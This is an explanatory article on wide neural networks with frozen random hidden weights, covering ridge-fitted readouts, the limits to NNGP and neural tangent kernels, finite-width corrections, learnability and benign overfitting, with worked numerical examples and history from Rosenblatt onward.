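# Wide neural networks with frozen random weights: why they generalise and where more width stops helping

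## What a network with frozen random weights is

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into a prediction by passing it through layers of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a numerical weight, and training ordinarily adjusts all the weights until the predictions match known examples. A random-feature model instead assigns random weights to its hidden layers, the layers between input and output, and keeps them fixed. Training changes only the last layer, the readout, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs.

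The hidden layers of such a network do not depend on the task, yet the network often predicts well on examples outside its training set. It usually predicts better with more hidden units, up to a point. How it compares with a network whose weights are all trained varies with the task.

### The model

The simplest version has one hidden layer. Given an input x, which is a list of d numbers, it computes

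f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x), with i running from 1 to N.

Each term of the sum belongs to one hidden unit. Unit i has its own list of d weights, wᵢ. It computes the weighted sum wᵢ · x of the input's coordinates and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. The running example is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The readout weight on unit i is aᵢ. The width of the network, N, is the number of hidden units, d is the input dimension, and n is the number of training examples.

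The random draw needs a scale. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) follows a common convention and draws each entry of wᵢ from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, which keeps wᵢ · x at roughly the same size whatever the input dimension. The factor 1/√N does a similar job for the output: a sum of N terms with random signs grows like √N, and the factor cancels that growth. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, use the same factor and collect the hidden outputs into one vector,

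φ(x) = (1/√N) [σ(w₁ · x), …, σ(w_N · x)],

so that f(x) = a · φ(x). The entries of φ(x) are the random features. Once the draw is over, φ is a fixed function. The prediction f bends and kinks as x changes, but it is linear in the readout weights a, and those are the only quantities left to fit. For this reason *To Grok Grokking* (2026) calls the ReLU version "a special case of linear regression".

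This holds at any depth, because the algebra of the readout only requires φ to stay fixed. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) defines the same model with any number of frozen layers and a prediction that is linear in the last frozen layer's outputs.

### Fitting the readout

The training data are n pairs (xⱼ, yⱼ), where yⱼ is the target for input xⱼ. The squared loss of a prediction is the square of its distance from the target. The training error is the average squared loss over the n training pairs, and the test error is the expected squared loss on a new pair from the same source. If the targets contain noise, every possible predictor has some test error.

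Ridge regression chooses the readout that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − a · φ(xⱼ))² + λ‖a‖².

The second term is the ridge penalty. It charges for the squared size of the readout weights, and λ ≥ 0 sets the price. Stack the n feature vectors as the rows of an n × N matrix Φ and the targets in a vector y. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives (ΦᵀΦ + nλI)a = Φᵀy, and therefore

a = (ΦᵀΦ + nλI)⁻¹Φᵀy = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y.

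For any λ > 0 this is the only minimum, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Training also does not require sending error signals back through the hidden layer. *CAWI* (2026), a paper on how to draw the frozen weights, states, "Training is a single linear solve." The two forms of the solution give the same readout but require different amounts of computation. The first inverts an N × N matrix and suits narrow networks, while the second inverts an n × n matrix and suits networks with more units than training examples. The second form uses the features of the training points only through their inner products, and the theory of very wide networks starts from this property.

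Without a penalty, the readout may be able to fit the training data exactly, which is called interpolation. It can do this for every set of targets when the n feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires N ≥ n. When N exceeds n, infinitely many readouts interpolate. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the interpolating readout with the smallest ‖a‖. Gradient descent started from a = 0 reaches the same readout because, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari note, on a quadratic loss it converges to the minimiser closest to its starting point.

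### Three units and three points

A small example shows what the readout can and cannot do. The input is a single number t with a constant 1 appended, so x = (t, 1) and d = 2. The constant lets the units switch on at different values of t. Suppose the random draw gives w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (2, −1) and w₃ = (−1, 1.5). The target rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 2. The training set contains only the points at t = 0, 1 and 2.

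As t increases, units 1 and 2 never fall and unit 3 never rises, so no single unit can go up and then come down, whatever its readout weight, but a combination of the three can. Solving three equations in three unknowns gives values of 1.5, −1.5 and −1 for aᵢ/√3, and the resulting curve passes through all three training points.

| t | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Tent | Interpolating readout | Ridge readout, λ = 0.01 |
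|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| 1 (training) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 2 (training) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The interpolating curve has zero training error but is wrong between the training points. It peaks at t = 0.5, where unit 2 switches on, whereas the tent peaks at t = 1. The ridge penalty reduces ‖a‖² from 16.5 to 5.8 and raises the training error from 0 to 0.04. The average squared error at the two midpoints falls from 0.31 to 0.07. The penalty happens to help here, but a much larger one would flatten the curve towards zero and make the fit worse.

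The kinks are a harder limitation to overcome. The curve can change slope only at t = −1, 0.5 and 1.5, where the three units switch on or off. The random draw fixed those places and the readout cannot move them, so no choice of a can reproduce the tent. More random units would scatter more kinks along the line, some of them close to t = 1.

### Where the idea came from

Random hidden connections are as old as trainable neural networks, though the early reason for them was biological. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, modelled how a brain might store and recognise patterns, and assumed that the most important networks are largely random at birth. Sensory units feed "association units" through scattered connections, and these feed response units. Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960), in *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*, describe the machine built on this plan. It had 400 light sensors, 512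 association units and eight response units, and small electric motors turned the potentiometers that held its memory.

Rosenblatt (1962) made the definition explicit in the book *Principles of Neurodynamics*. In his "simple perceptron", the connections from sensory to association units stay fixed and only the connections to the response unit vary. The training rule differed from ridge regression, but the split between fixed and trained weights is the one described above. The book also proves that a perceptron of this type exists for every classification of on-off patterns. The proof gives each possible pattern its own association unit, which on a 400-point retina would take 2⁴⁰⁰ units. A machine built this way would not generalise, because no unit responds to two patterns, so training on one pattern has no effect on any other. Rosenblatt listed weak generalisation to new stimuli among the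 main deficiencies of simple perceptrons. He analysed it with a table of "generalization coefficients", which for the simplest training rule are the share of association units that respond to both of two given patterns. These coefficients are an early example of what later authors call a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs.

By the 1990s engineers could train all the layers, so random weights had to be justified on other grounds. According to *On the impressive performance of randomly weighted encoders in summarization tasks* (2020), Schmidt and colleagues found in 1992 that networks with fixed random weights matched the accuracy of fully trained ones on low-dimensional problems, and varied less from run to run. Extreme learning machines, which Guang-Bin Huang and colleagues introduced in the 2000s, used this approach as a fast general-purpose method for classification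 and regression. *Reservoir Computing* (2025) credits that group with proofs that such networks can approximate any function, and with applications such as medical diagnosis. *Distributed Supervised Learning using Neural Networks* (2016) records complaints that the new name relabelled older work, in particular the random vector functional-link network, which has the same frozen layer.

Echo state networks, which IEEE's *Echo state networks* dates to 2001, apply the idea to sequences. A recurrent network feeds its past activity back into itself, and its internal weights were known to be hard to train. Jaeger's *Adaptive Nonlinear System Identification with Echo State Networks* keeps these weights fixed. A large "reservoir" of recurrent units responds to the incoming signal, and linear regression fits a map from that response to the desired output.

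Rahimi and Recht came to random features by trying to speed up kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples and become very slow as the training set grows. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), they started from a chosen kernel and designed random features whose inner products approximate it, so that a quick linear fit could replace the slow machine. On a census classification task with 32,000 examples, 500 random sinusoids and a ridge readout took 9 seconds and misclassified 14.9% of test cases, while an exact support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier, took 7 minutes and misclassified 15.1%. The choice of features mattered more on a forest-cover task with 522,000 examples, where the exact machine took 44 hours and reached 2.2% error. Random sinusoids only got down to 11.6%, but features based on randomly placed grids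 matched the 2.2% in 25 minutes.

A year later the same pair dropped the requirement that the features imitate a kernel chosen in advance. In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), they draw the parameters of arbitrary bounded units at random, freeze them and fit only the weights on the units' outputs. The main theorem limits how much worse the result can be than the best function in a certain class. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n + 1/√N, where n is the number of training examples and N is the number of units. With n fixed, extra width shrinks only the second term. An upper bound cannot show where the error stops falling, but this one suggests that width and data are not interchangeable. The experiments compared random units with AdaBoost, which selects its units to suit the data. AdaBoost needed fewer units for a given accuracy, but the random version reached the same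 accuracy in a tenth to a thousandth of the time.

The main attraction of random-feature models used to be their speed. Theorists now use them to study why large networks generalise, because they are neural networks simple enough for exact calculation. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), which applies random features to financial forecasting, attributes the recent revival of theoretical interest in them to their close connection with networks whose weights barely change during training.

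### The fully trained counterpart

Comparing a frozen network with a fully trained one shows how much freezing the weights hurts performance. The two have the same layers, width and activation, and their weights start from the same kind of random draw, but in the fully trained network gradient descent adjusts the wᵢ as well as the aᵢ. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) studies both kinds, and selects the ridge penalty for the random-feature version on validation data so that a badly chosen penalty does not determine the result.

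A one-hidden-layer network has N adjustable numbers if its hidden weights are frozen and N(d + 1) if they are trained. With the Mark I's dimensions, d = 400 and N = 512, that is 512 against 205,312. Training all the weights also rules out the closed-form solution, because the loss is no longer a convex quadratic in the weights. But full training can move the kinks, so two ReLU units are enough to reproduce the tent exactly between t = 0 and t = 2, as σ(t) − 2σ(t − 1). Random units can only approach it, and only by using many of them.

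Fitting the training data doesn't guarantee good predictions on new inputs, so a theory of these networks has to explain why a readout on features drawn without reference to the task should predict well. If it does, and adding units takes little computation, the next question is how far the error keeps falling with width and what stops it. Even when more width no longer helps, the network may still perform worse than a fully trained one. Whether freezing the hidden layers was worthwhile depends on the size of that gap, the tasks on which it appears, and how much training of those layers it takes to close it.

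## How a very wide random layer becomes a fixed kernel

The predictions of a random-feature model depend on its hidden units only through inner products of feature vectors. Each inner product is an average over the units, so it varies less from one random draw to the next as the layer gets wider. At infinite width the variation disappears, and the network makes the same predictions as a kernel method with a fixed kernel.

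### From features to similarities

With the ridge readout a = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y, the prediction for an input x is

f(x) = φ(x) · a = φ(x)ᵀΦᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y.

The inner product of two feature vectors is

K_N(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ · x) σ(wᵢ · x′).

This function is a kernel. For ReLU units it is large when many units respond strongly to both inputs. The matrix ΦΦᵀ contains its values for all pairs of training inputs, and K_N without arguments will stand for that matrix. The prediction becomes

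f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ K_N(x, xⱼ), with c = (K_N + nλI)⁻¹y.

This is kernel ridge regression, which predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs. Misiakiewicz and Montanari state the equivalence for any feature map, so it holds exactly at every width.

The two forms agree for the three-unit network from the tent example. Under its kernel, the similarities of t = 0.5 to the training points t = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1.17 and 1.5. Without a penalty, the coefficients cⱼ are −7.5, 16.5 and −7. The sum of the similarities weighted by these coefficients is 1.25, the same value that the interpolating readout gave at t = 0.5.

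### The ReLU kernel

Each term of K_N(x, x′) involves one hidden unit, and the units' weights are independent draws from one distribution. By the law of large numbers, their average approaches the expected value of a single term:

K(x, x′) = E_w[σ(w · x) σ(w · x′)].

For a fixed training set, the kernel matrix has a fixed number of entries, and all of them converge. For λ > 0, the inverse of K_N + nλI changes continuously with those entries, so the predictions converge to those of kernel ridge regression with K, which is the kernel limit.

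For ReLU units the average has a simple formula. Suppose the inputs have length 1 and the entries of w are standard normal, which gives w · x the same variance as inputs of length √d with weights of variance 1/d. Let θ be the angle between x and x′. Only the part of w in the plane of the two inputs affects w · x and w · x′. That part has a random length r, whose square averages 2, and a uniformly random direction. If its direction makes an angle α with x, then w · x = r cos α and w · x′ = r cos(α − θ). Both are positive only when α lies between θ − π/2 and π/2. Averaging their product over that range gives

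K(x, x′) = (1/π) ∫ cos α cos(α − θ) dα = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π.

*Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (Cho and Saul, 2011) gives this formula as one of a family of kernels that mimic large random networks. Its version is twice as large because its definition includes a factor of 2. For inputs of other lengths, the formula is multiplied by ‖x‖‖x′‖.

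| Angle between inputs | K | Standard deviation of K_N, N = 100 | Standard deviation of K_N, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 0.112 | 0.0112 |
| 60° | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.0078 |
| 90° | 0.16 | 0.047 | 0.0047 |
| 120° | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Perpendicular inputs still have positive similarity because ReLU outputs are never negative. Opposite inputs have zero similarity because no unit responds to both. The kernel depends only on the inputs' lengths and the angle between them, so it does not reflect which input coordinates matter for a task.

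The random error comes from averaging a finite number of units. At 0°, each unit contributes max(0, z)², where z is standard normal. This contribution has mean 1/2 and variance 5/4, so the average over N units has a standard deviation of √1.25/√N, or about 1.12/√N. The error shrinks as 1/√N at every angle, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many units.

Small errors in individual similarities do not guarantee accurate predictions. Misiakiewicz and Montanari stress that convergence for each pair of inputs does not show how wide the network must be. One obstacle is that K_N has rank at most N. With 100 units and 1,000 training examples, at least 900 of its eigenvalues are exactly zero, whereas the limiting matrix generally has none. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Overparameterized Random Feature Regression with Nearly Orthogonal Data*, prove that the whole matrix concentrates around its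 average once N is much larger than n. In their simulations with 500 random training points in 500 dimensions, the differences in training and test error between the network and its kernel limit shrank at least as fast as 1/√N.

### The wide network as a Gaussian process

The same kernel describes a wide network before any training. Let the readout weights aᵢ be independent standard normal numbers. For any given hidden weights, f(x) is then a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, so its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. This makes f a Gaussian process, with mean zero and covariance K_N(x, x′). As the width grows, K_N approaches K whatever the hidden draw, so the untrained network becomes a draw from a Gaussian process with covariance K. K is therefore called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) traces the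 result for one hidden layer to Neal's work in 1994 and lists later extensions to deep and convolutional networks.

Bayesian inference treats this random function as a prior, a distribution over possible functions before any data arrive, and updates it on the training set. Suppose each target equals the function's value plus Gaussian noise of variance s². Write K(x, X) for the row of similarities between x and the training inputs, and K(X, x) for the same numbers as a column. The updated distribution, the posterior, is again Gaussian at each input, with

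mean K(x, X)(K + s²I)⁻¹y

and variance K(x, x) − K(x, X)(K + s²I)⁻¹K(X, x).

The posterior mean is the kernel ridge prediction with nλ = s². Fitting the readout of an infinitely wide random-feature model with a ridge penalty therefore gives this mean, and the penalty corresponds to an assumed amount of noise. The fit does not give the posterior variance, which *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) interprets as a measure of confidence in the prediction.

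A single noiseless training example with target 1 shows how training changes the mean and standard deviation. Before training, the function's value at any unit-length input has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71. At an input 60° from the training example, the posterior mean is 0.304/0.50, or about 0.61, and the standard deviation falls to 0.56. At the input opposite the training example, the similarity is zero, so the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation at 0.71.

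### Bayesian updating of every layer

So far the hidden weights have been one known draw. A fully Bayesian treatment also places a prior on them and updates the distribution of every weight in the network. At infinite width, this gives the same posterior over functions. That posterior depends only on the prior over functions and the probability of the data under each function, and the prior is the same Gaussian process in both treatments because practically every hidden draw gives the kernel K. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a fixed dataset, the exact posterior of the full network converges to the Gaussian process posterior as all the layers widen.

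Different hidden weights can produce the same function, so equal distributions over functions do not imply equal distributions over hidden weights. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hidden draw is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the training targets given that draw. After averaging over the readout weights, the probability of the targets is a Gaussian density with covariance K_N + s²I, so it depends on the hidden draw only through K_N. In a very wide layer, nearly all draws have almost the same K_N and therefore give the targets almost the same probability, so the posterior over hidden weights approaches the prior. Conditioning on the data thus changes the distribution over output functions while leaving the distribution of hidden features nearly unchanged.

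In a finite network with several outputs, such as a classifier with one output per class, the outputs share hidden units, so evidence about one output can change which hidden weights are plausible and affect the other outputs. At infinite width the network loses this connection and the outputs stay independent, which *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* calls "an absurdly stubborn set of beliefs".

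The argument does not extend to every wide network. At finite width, different draws of the hidden weights give different kernels K_N, and Bayesian updating raises the probability of draws whose kernels suit the targets. Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian updating because it follows one path from a starting point instead of averaging over all the weights that fit.

### The neural tangent kernel

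When gradient descent trains all the layers of a very wide network, a different kernel describes the result. A small gradient step on the training examples changes the prediction at x by an amount that depends on how the gradient of f(x) with respect to the weights lines up with the gradients at the training inputs. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of these gradients in the infinite-width limit. For one hidden layer of finite width, it is

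Θ_N(x, x′) = K_N(x, x′) + (x · x′) (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ² σ′(wᵢ · x) σ′(wᵢ · x′),

where σ′ is the slope of the activation. The readout weights contribute K_N and the hidden weights contribute the rest. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. If the readout weights start as standard normal numbers, the average over units approaches the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs, which is (π − θ)/2π. For unit-length inputs the limit is

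Θ(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + cos θ (π − θ)/2π.

This matches the formula in the survey *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020) up to a factor of 2. The NTK is 1 at 0°, 0.47 at 60° and 0.16 at 90°. It falls off faster with angle than the NNGP kernel, which is 0.61 at 60° when scaled to equal 1 at 0°.

The hidden weights do move during this training, but only slightly. Because the sum is multiplied by 1/√N, the gradient with respect to any one unit's weights is of order 1/√N, and so is the total movement of those weights. Each unit's movement changes the output by about 1/N, so the N units together produce a change that does not shrink with width, even though each feature stays almost the same. Misiakiewicz and Montanari therefore replace the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights. This expansion is linear in the weights, just as a random-feature model is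 linear in its readout.

Novak and colleagues report that at infinite width the NTK stays constant throughout training, and an exact formula describes how the predictions change. Training to convergence with squared loss and no penalty gives, on average over initial weights, the interpolating kernel regression with Θ in place of K. They compared this theory with 100 finite networks, each with 2,048 units per hidden layer, trained on a noisy sine curve. The learning curves and the spread of the predictions agreed closely with the infinite-width calculation.

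Training all the layers can therefore lead to the NNGP kernel, if the training is Bayesian updating, or to the NTK, if it is gradient descent. Neither limit includes feature learning, because the hidden weights keep their prior distribution in the Bayesian case and gradient descent moves each of them too little to change the features. The gradient-descent result depends on the 1/√N scaling, and other scalings allow features to change even at infinite width.

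### Why the average kernel is not enough at finite width

With one hidden layer, the average of K_N over random draws equals K at every width. The network's average error still differs from the kernel limit's error, because the predictor depends nonlinearly on K_N through the inverse of K_N + nλI.

For a single training example with target 1, as before, the squared training error is [γ/(K_N + γ)]², where γ = nλ and K_N is the example's similarity to itself. With γ = 0.1 and K_N at its average of 0.5, the error is 0.028. A draw with K_N below 0.5 raises the error more than a draw equally far above 0.5 lowers it, so the average error is higher than 0.028, by about 11% for N = 100 and about 0.1% for N = 10,000.

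Fluctuations also change the average prediction in a systematic way. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, show that the prediction averaged over random draws is close to that of the limiting kernel with a larger penalty. Their effective penalty γ̃ solves

γ̃ = γ + (γ̃/N) Σⱼ ρⱼ/(γ̃ + ρⱼ),

where ρⱼ are the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix K. If all the eigenvalues are much larger than γ̃, the sum is close to n and γ̃ is about γ/(1 − n/N). A network with twice as many units as training examples then acts, on average, like its kernel limit with double the penalty. With ten times as many units the increase is only 11%. The proof assumes features that are themselves draws from a Gaussian process, which ReLU features are not. In a test on 100 images of handwritten digits, the formula predicted the test error of the averaged predictor almost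 perfectly.

When there is no penalty and N ≥ n, Jacot and colleagues find that the average prediction exactly equals the kernel limit's prediction. A single network still has a higher expected test error than the limit, because its predictions scatter around that average.

*Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* calculates how fluctuations change the training and test errors. It splits the kernel matrix into its mean and a random deviation, then expands the average errors to second order in the deviation. Terms linear in the deviation average to zero, so the correction depends on the covariances between kernel entries. Physicists call such corrections "loop" terms. The correction shrinks as 1/N when the training set, depth and γ stay fixed, and the omitted terms shrink at least as fast as N^(−3/2). In deeper networks the mean kernel can also vary with width, so the calculation expands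 around the exact mean at each width rather than the infinite-width kernel.

The only covariances needed for the training error are those among the similarities between training inputs. The test error also needs the covariances between these similarities and those between training inputs and new inputs. The paper proves this with two feature maps that agree on every training input but differ at a new point. Their test corrections differ even though their training corrections are the same, so no formula based on the training kernel alone can be right for both.

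The experiments used 32 one-dimensional training inputs, three target functions, tanh and ReLU units, and widths from 256 to 2,048, with 6,000 random draws of the features in each setting. At γ = 0.1, they gave 126 comparisons between predicted and measured values of the training error, the test error and the difference between them. The correction brought the prediction closer to the measurement in all 126. By a conservative measure based on confidence bounds, it reduced the discrepancy at least 10.7-fold, with a median of 72-fold. In a separate test at γ = 0.2, leaving the covariances between training and new inputs out of the correction moved the test-error prediction in the wrong direction for all three test distributions, making the discrepancy 2.6 to 4.1 times as large as with no correction.

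The accuracy of the correction depends on γ as well as on the layer's width. A kernel matrix often has some eigenvalues close to zero, and in those directions the inverse magnifies small fluctuations unless γ is large enough. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* measures this by the size of (G + γI)⁻¹(K_N − G), where G is the mean kernel matrix. The second-order correction becomes unreliable when this size approaches 1. At γ = 0.001, every draw exceeded 1 in at least one of the tested settings, while at γ = 1 none did. Greater width allowed a smaller γ. In the hardest case, ReLU units fitting |x|, the median relative error left in the corrected test prediction was 8.3% at γ = 0.005 and under 0.004% at γ = 0.5.

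These corrections apply to a training set of fixed size n. In the paper's experiments with four values of n, the correction to the training error shrank as n increased at γ = 0.01 but grew at γ = 0.2, so the results do not give a general rule for how quickly width must grow with the training set.

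## Why a trained readout on random features predicts well on new data

The kernel K of an infinitely wide random layer does not depend on the training targets, so it suits some tasks better than others. It determines how many examples the model needs to learn a given function. The model predicts well on new inputs when the target consists mostly of functions it can learn from few examples.

### Eigenmodes

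For a given distribution of inputs, a kernel decomposes into eigenmodes:

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′).

Each eigenmode φᵢ is a function of the input. Over the input distribution, its square averages 1 and its product with any other eigenmode averages 0. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the weight of mode i in the kernel, and the modes are numbered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. To avoid confusion with the eigenvalues, δ stands for nλ, the amount that the ridge penalty adds to the diagonal of the kernel matrix.

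For example, when the inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the eigenmodes of the ReLU kernel are a constant and a series of waves, with one sine and one cosine for each number of cycles around the circle. The eigenvalues are 0.203 for the constant, 0.125 for one cycle, 0.023 for two, 0 for three and 0.0009 for four, so slowly varying functions account for most of their sum.

The target function is a sum of the same functions, f*(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φᵢ(x), and mode i contributes vᵢ² to the average of f*(x)². Each training target yⱼ equals f*(xⱼ) plus independent noise of variance s².

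### Learnability

Small eigenvalues slow learning because the readout needs larger weights to produce the corresponding functions. A readout that produces Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ has a squared size ‖a‖² of at least Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ. On the circle, this minimum is about 139 times as large for a four-cycle wave as for a one-cycle wave of the same height.

Suppose first that the training error equalled its average over all possible inputs. Ridge regression would then balance the squared error (vᵢ − cᵢ)² against the cost (δ/n)cᵢ²/λᵢ separately in each mode, and the best coefficient would be cᵢ = vᵢλᵢ/(λᵢ + δ/n). With a finite training set, the model on average shrinks the modes in the same way, but by more. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, call the remaining share of a mode its learnability:

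Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), where κ solves n = Σᵢ Lᵢ + δ/κ.

The number κ acts as a threshold. The model captures most of a mode whose eigenvalue is well above κ, half of one whose eigenvalue equals κ, and almost none of one whose eigenvalue is far below κ. More training examples lower κ, and a larger ridge raises it.

The equation for κ also limits the total learnability. Since δ/κ cannot be negative, the learnabilities add up to at most n, and to exactly n when there is no ridge. Simon and colleagues call this a conservation law. Predictions are always combinations of the n functions K(x, xⱼ). Without a ridge, a model trained on its own predictions would reproduce them, so the map from target to prediction is a projection onto an n-dimensional space. The trace of a projection equals its dimension, so the sum of the learnabilities, which is the trace of this map, equals n. Each training example therefore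 adds one unit to the total when there is no ridge, and the kernel determines how the total is divided among the modes.

With eigenvalues λᵢ = i⁻², ten training examples and no ridge, the equation gives κ ≈ 0.022, and the learnabilities of modes 1, 10 and 30 are about 0.98, 0.31 and 0.05. The first ten modes account for 6.2 of the total learnability of ten, and the infinitely many modes above them account for the other 3.8. Mode 30 would need about 47 examples to reach a learnability of one half.

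### The error formula

The expected test error follows from the learnabilities:

E = [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + s²] / (1 − q/n), where q = Σᵢ Lᵢ².

The model misses a share 1 − Lᵢ of mode i, which leaves an error of (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² in that mode. The term s² is the noise in the new target, which no model can predict. The denominator accounts for the random choice of training examples. The part of the target that the model misses acts like noise in the training data, and the model partly fits it with modes that it can learn. The quantity q is roughly the number of modes that the model has learned well. The closer q gets to n, the more the division magnifies the error.

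For the eigenvalues i⁻², the table gives the error on noiseless targets that consist of a single mode with vᵢ² = 1.

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Learnability, n = 10 | Test error, n = 10 | Learnability, n = 100 | Test error, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 1.00 | under 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| 30 | 0.0011 | 0.05 | 1.73 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 1.89 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

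Always predicting zero would give an error of 1 on each of these targets. With ten examples, the interpolating model does worse than that on modes 30 and 100, because ten points are too few to distinguish a rapidly varying function from a slower one that passes through the same values. The smallest readout produces a slower function, which is wrong almost everywhere between the points.

A ridge reduces this damage but slows the learning of useful modes. With ten examples and δ = 0.55, the error on mode 30 falls from 1.73 to 1.22, while the error on mode 1 rises from 0.001 to 0.010. Simon and colleagues prove from the formula that extra training examples never raise the error when the ridge is set to its best value.

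By the same calculation, the training error is (δ/nκ)² times the test error. With δ = 0.55, it is about 31% of the test error. Without a ridge, the training error is zero.

Several research groups have derived this error formula, usually by treating the values of the eigenmodes at random inputs as independent Gaussian numbers. Real eigenmodes don't satisfy this assumption, since the values of a sine and a cosine at the same point determine each other. The approximation works because the errors depend on sums over many modes and examples, where such details tend to average out. Simon and colleagues tested an extension of the formula to finite networks with random ReLU features. The networks had to separate CIFAR-10 photographs of things one can ride, such as horses and trucks, from the remaining classes. With 256 training images, the measured training and test errors closely matched the predictions.

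In *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) prove, without the Gaussian assumption, that kernel ridge regression shrinks each mode by a factor of this form when the input dimension is high. The proof requires conditions that they verify for inputs on a sphere and for inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. One condition is that the leading modes have values of similar size across most inputs, instead of being concentrated on a few.

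### Why exact fitting need not hurt

A model that interpolates noisy data reproduces the noise at every training input. Its predictions elsewhere depend on which interpolating function it fits. Without a ridge penalty, the fit has the smallest ‖a‖, and therefore the smallest Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ, among all functions that pass through the data. This rules out large contributions from low-eigenvalue modes unless fitting the data requires them.

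In high dimensions, the kernel also supplies a ridge of its own. Multiplying the equation for κ by κ gives nκ = δ + Σᵢ κLᵢ. For a mode with an eigenvalue far below κ, the product κLᵢ is close to λᵢ. If the model learns the first m modes almost fully and the rest hardly at all, then

(n − m)κ ≈ δ + Σ λᵢ, with the sum over all modes beyond m.

The sum of the unlearned modes' eigenvalues has the same effect as δ, so κ stays positive even when δ is zero. Misiakiewicz and Montanari call this "self-induced regularization".

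The ReLU kernel shows where the extra ridge comes from. For inputs of length 1 whose angle has cosine t, its formula expands to

K = 0.159 + 0.25t + 0.080t² + 0.007t⁴ + …

The terms beyond 0.25t add up to 0.091 at t = 1, where an input is compared with itself. Two random inputs in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with t typically around 0.1 in size, so for them these terms add up to only 0.0008. The terms therefore add 0.091 to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and very little to the other entries. Those small additions have little combined effect as long as n is far below the number of quadratic modes, which is about d²/2. The higher terms then act like 0.091 times the identity matrix, which is what a ridge of δ = 0.091 would add.

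The same terms let the model fit the noise without making its predictions much worse. They add a narrow spike at each training example, which falls to less than 1% of its peak height at a typical new input, because new inputs in high dimensions rarely land close to a training example. Misiakiewicz and Montanari split the interpolating function into two parts. A smooth part approximates the target and makes the predictions. A spiky part fits what remains at each training input, including the noise, and is close to zero almost everywhere else.

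Overfitting is benign when a model interpolates noisy data and its test error still approaches the noise level s² as n grows. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give three conditions that are together sufficient. First, the target lies mostly in the leading modes. Second, the number of modes with eigenvalues above κ becomes small compared with n, so learning them uses few of the examples. Third, far more than n of the modes below κ have eigenvalues of similar size, so each absorbs only a little of the noise.

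Many kernels do not meet these conditions. If the eigenvalues fall as a power law i^(−α), the number of learned modes and the effective number of modes left for the noise both grow in proportion to n, so some noise always enters the learned modes. In the example with λᵢ = i⁻² and n = 10, interpolation multiplies s² by 1.90. Simon and colleagues show that this factor tends to α as n grows, so here it approaches 2. The added error is limited, but more data does not remove it. It becomes negligible only as α approaches 1, where the eigenvalues fall about as slowly as they can while keeping a finite sum.

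### The polynomial staircase

High-dimensional inputs without a preferred direction meet the conditions over wide ranges of n. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, as the ReLU kernel does, then the eigenmodes are polynomials. There are about d^ℓ/ℓ! modes of degree ℓ, and by symmetry they all have the same eigenvalue, which is of order d^(−ℓ) for a typical kernel.

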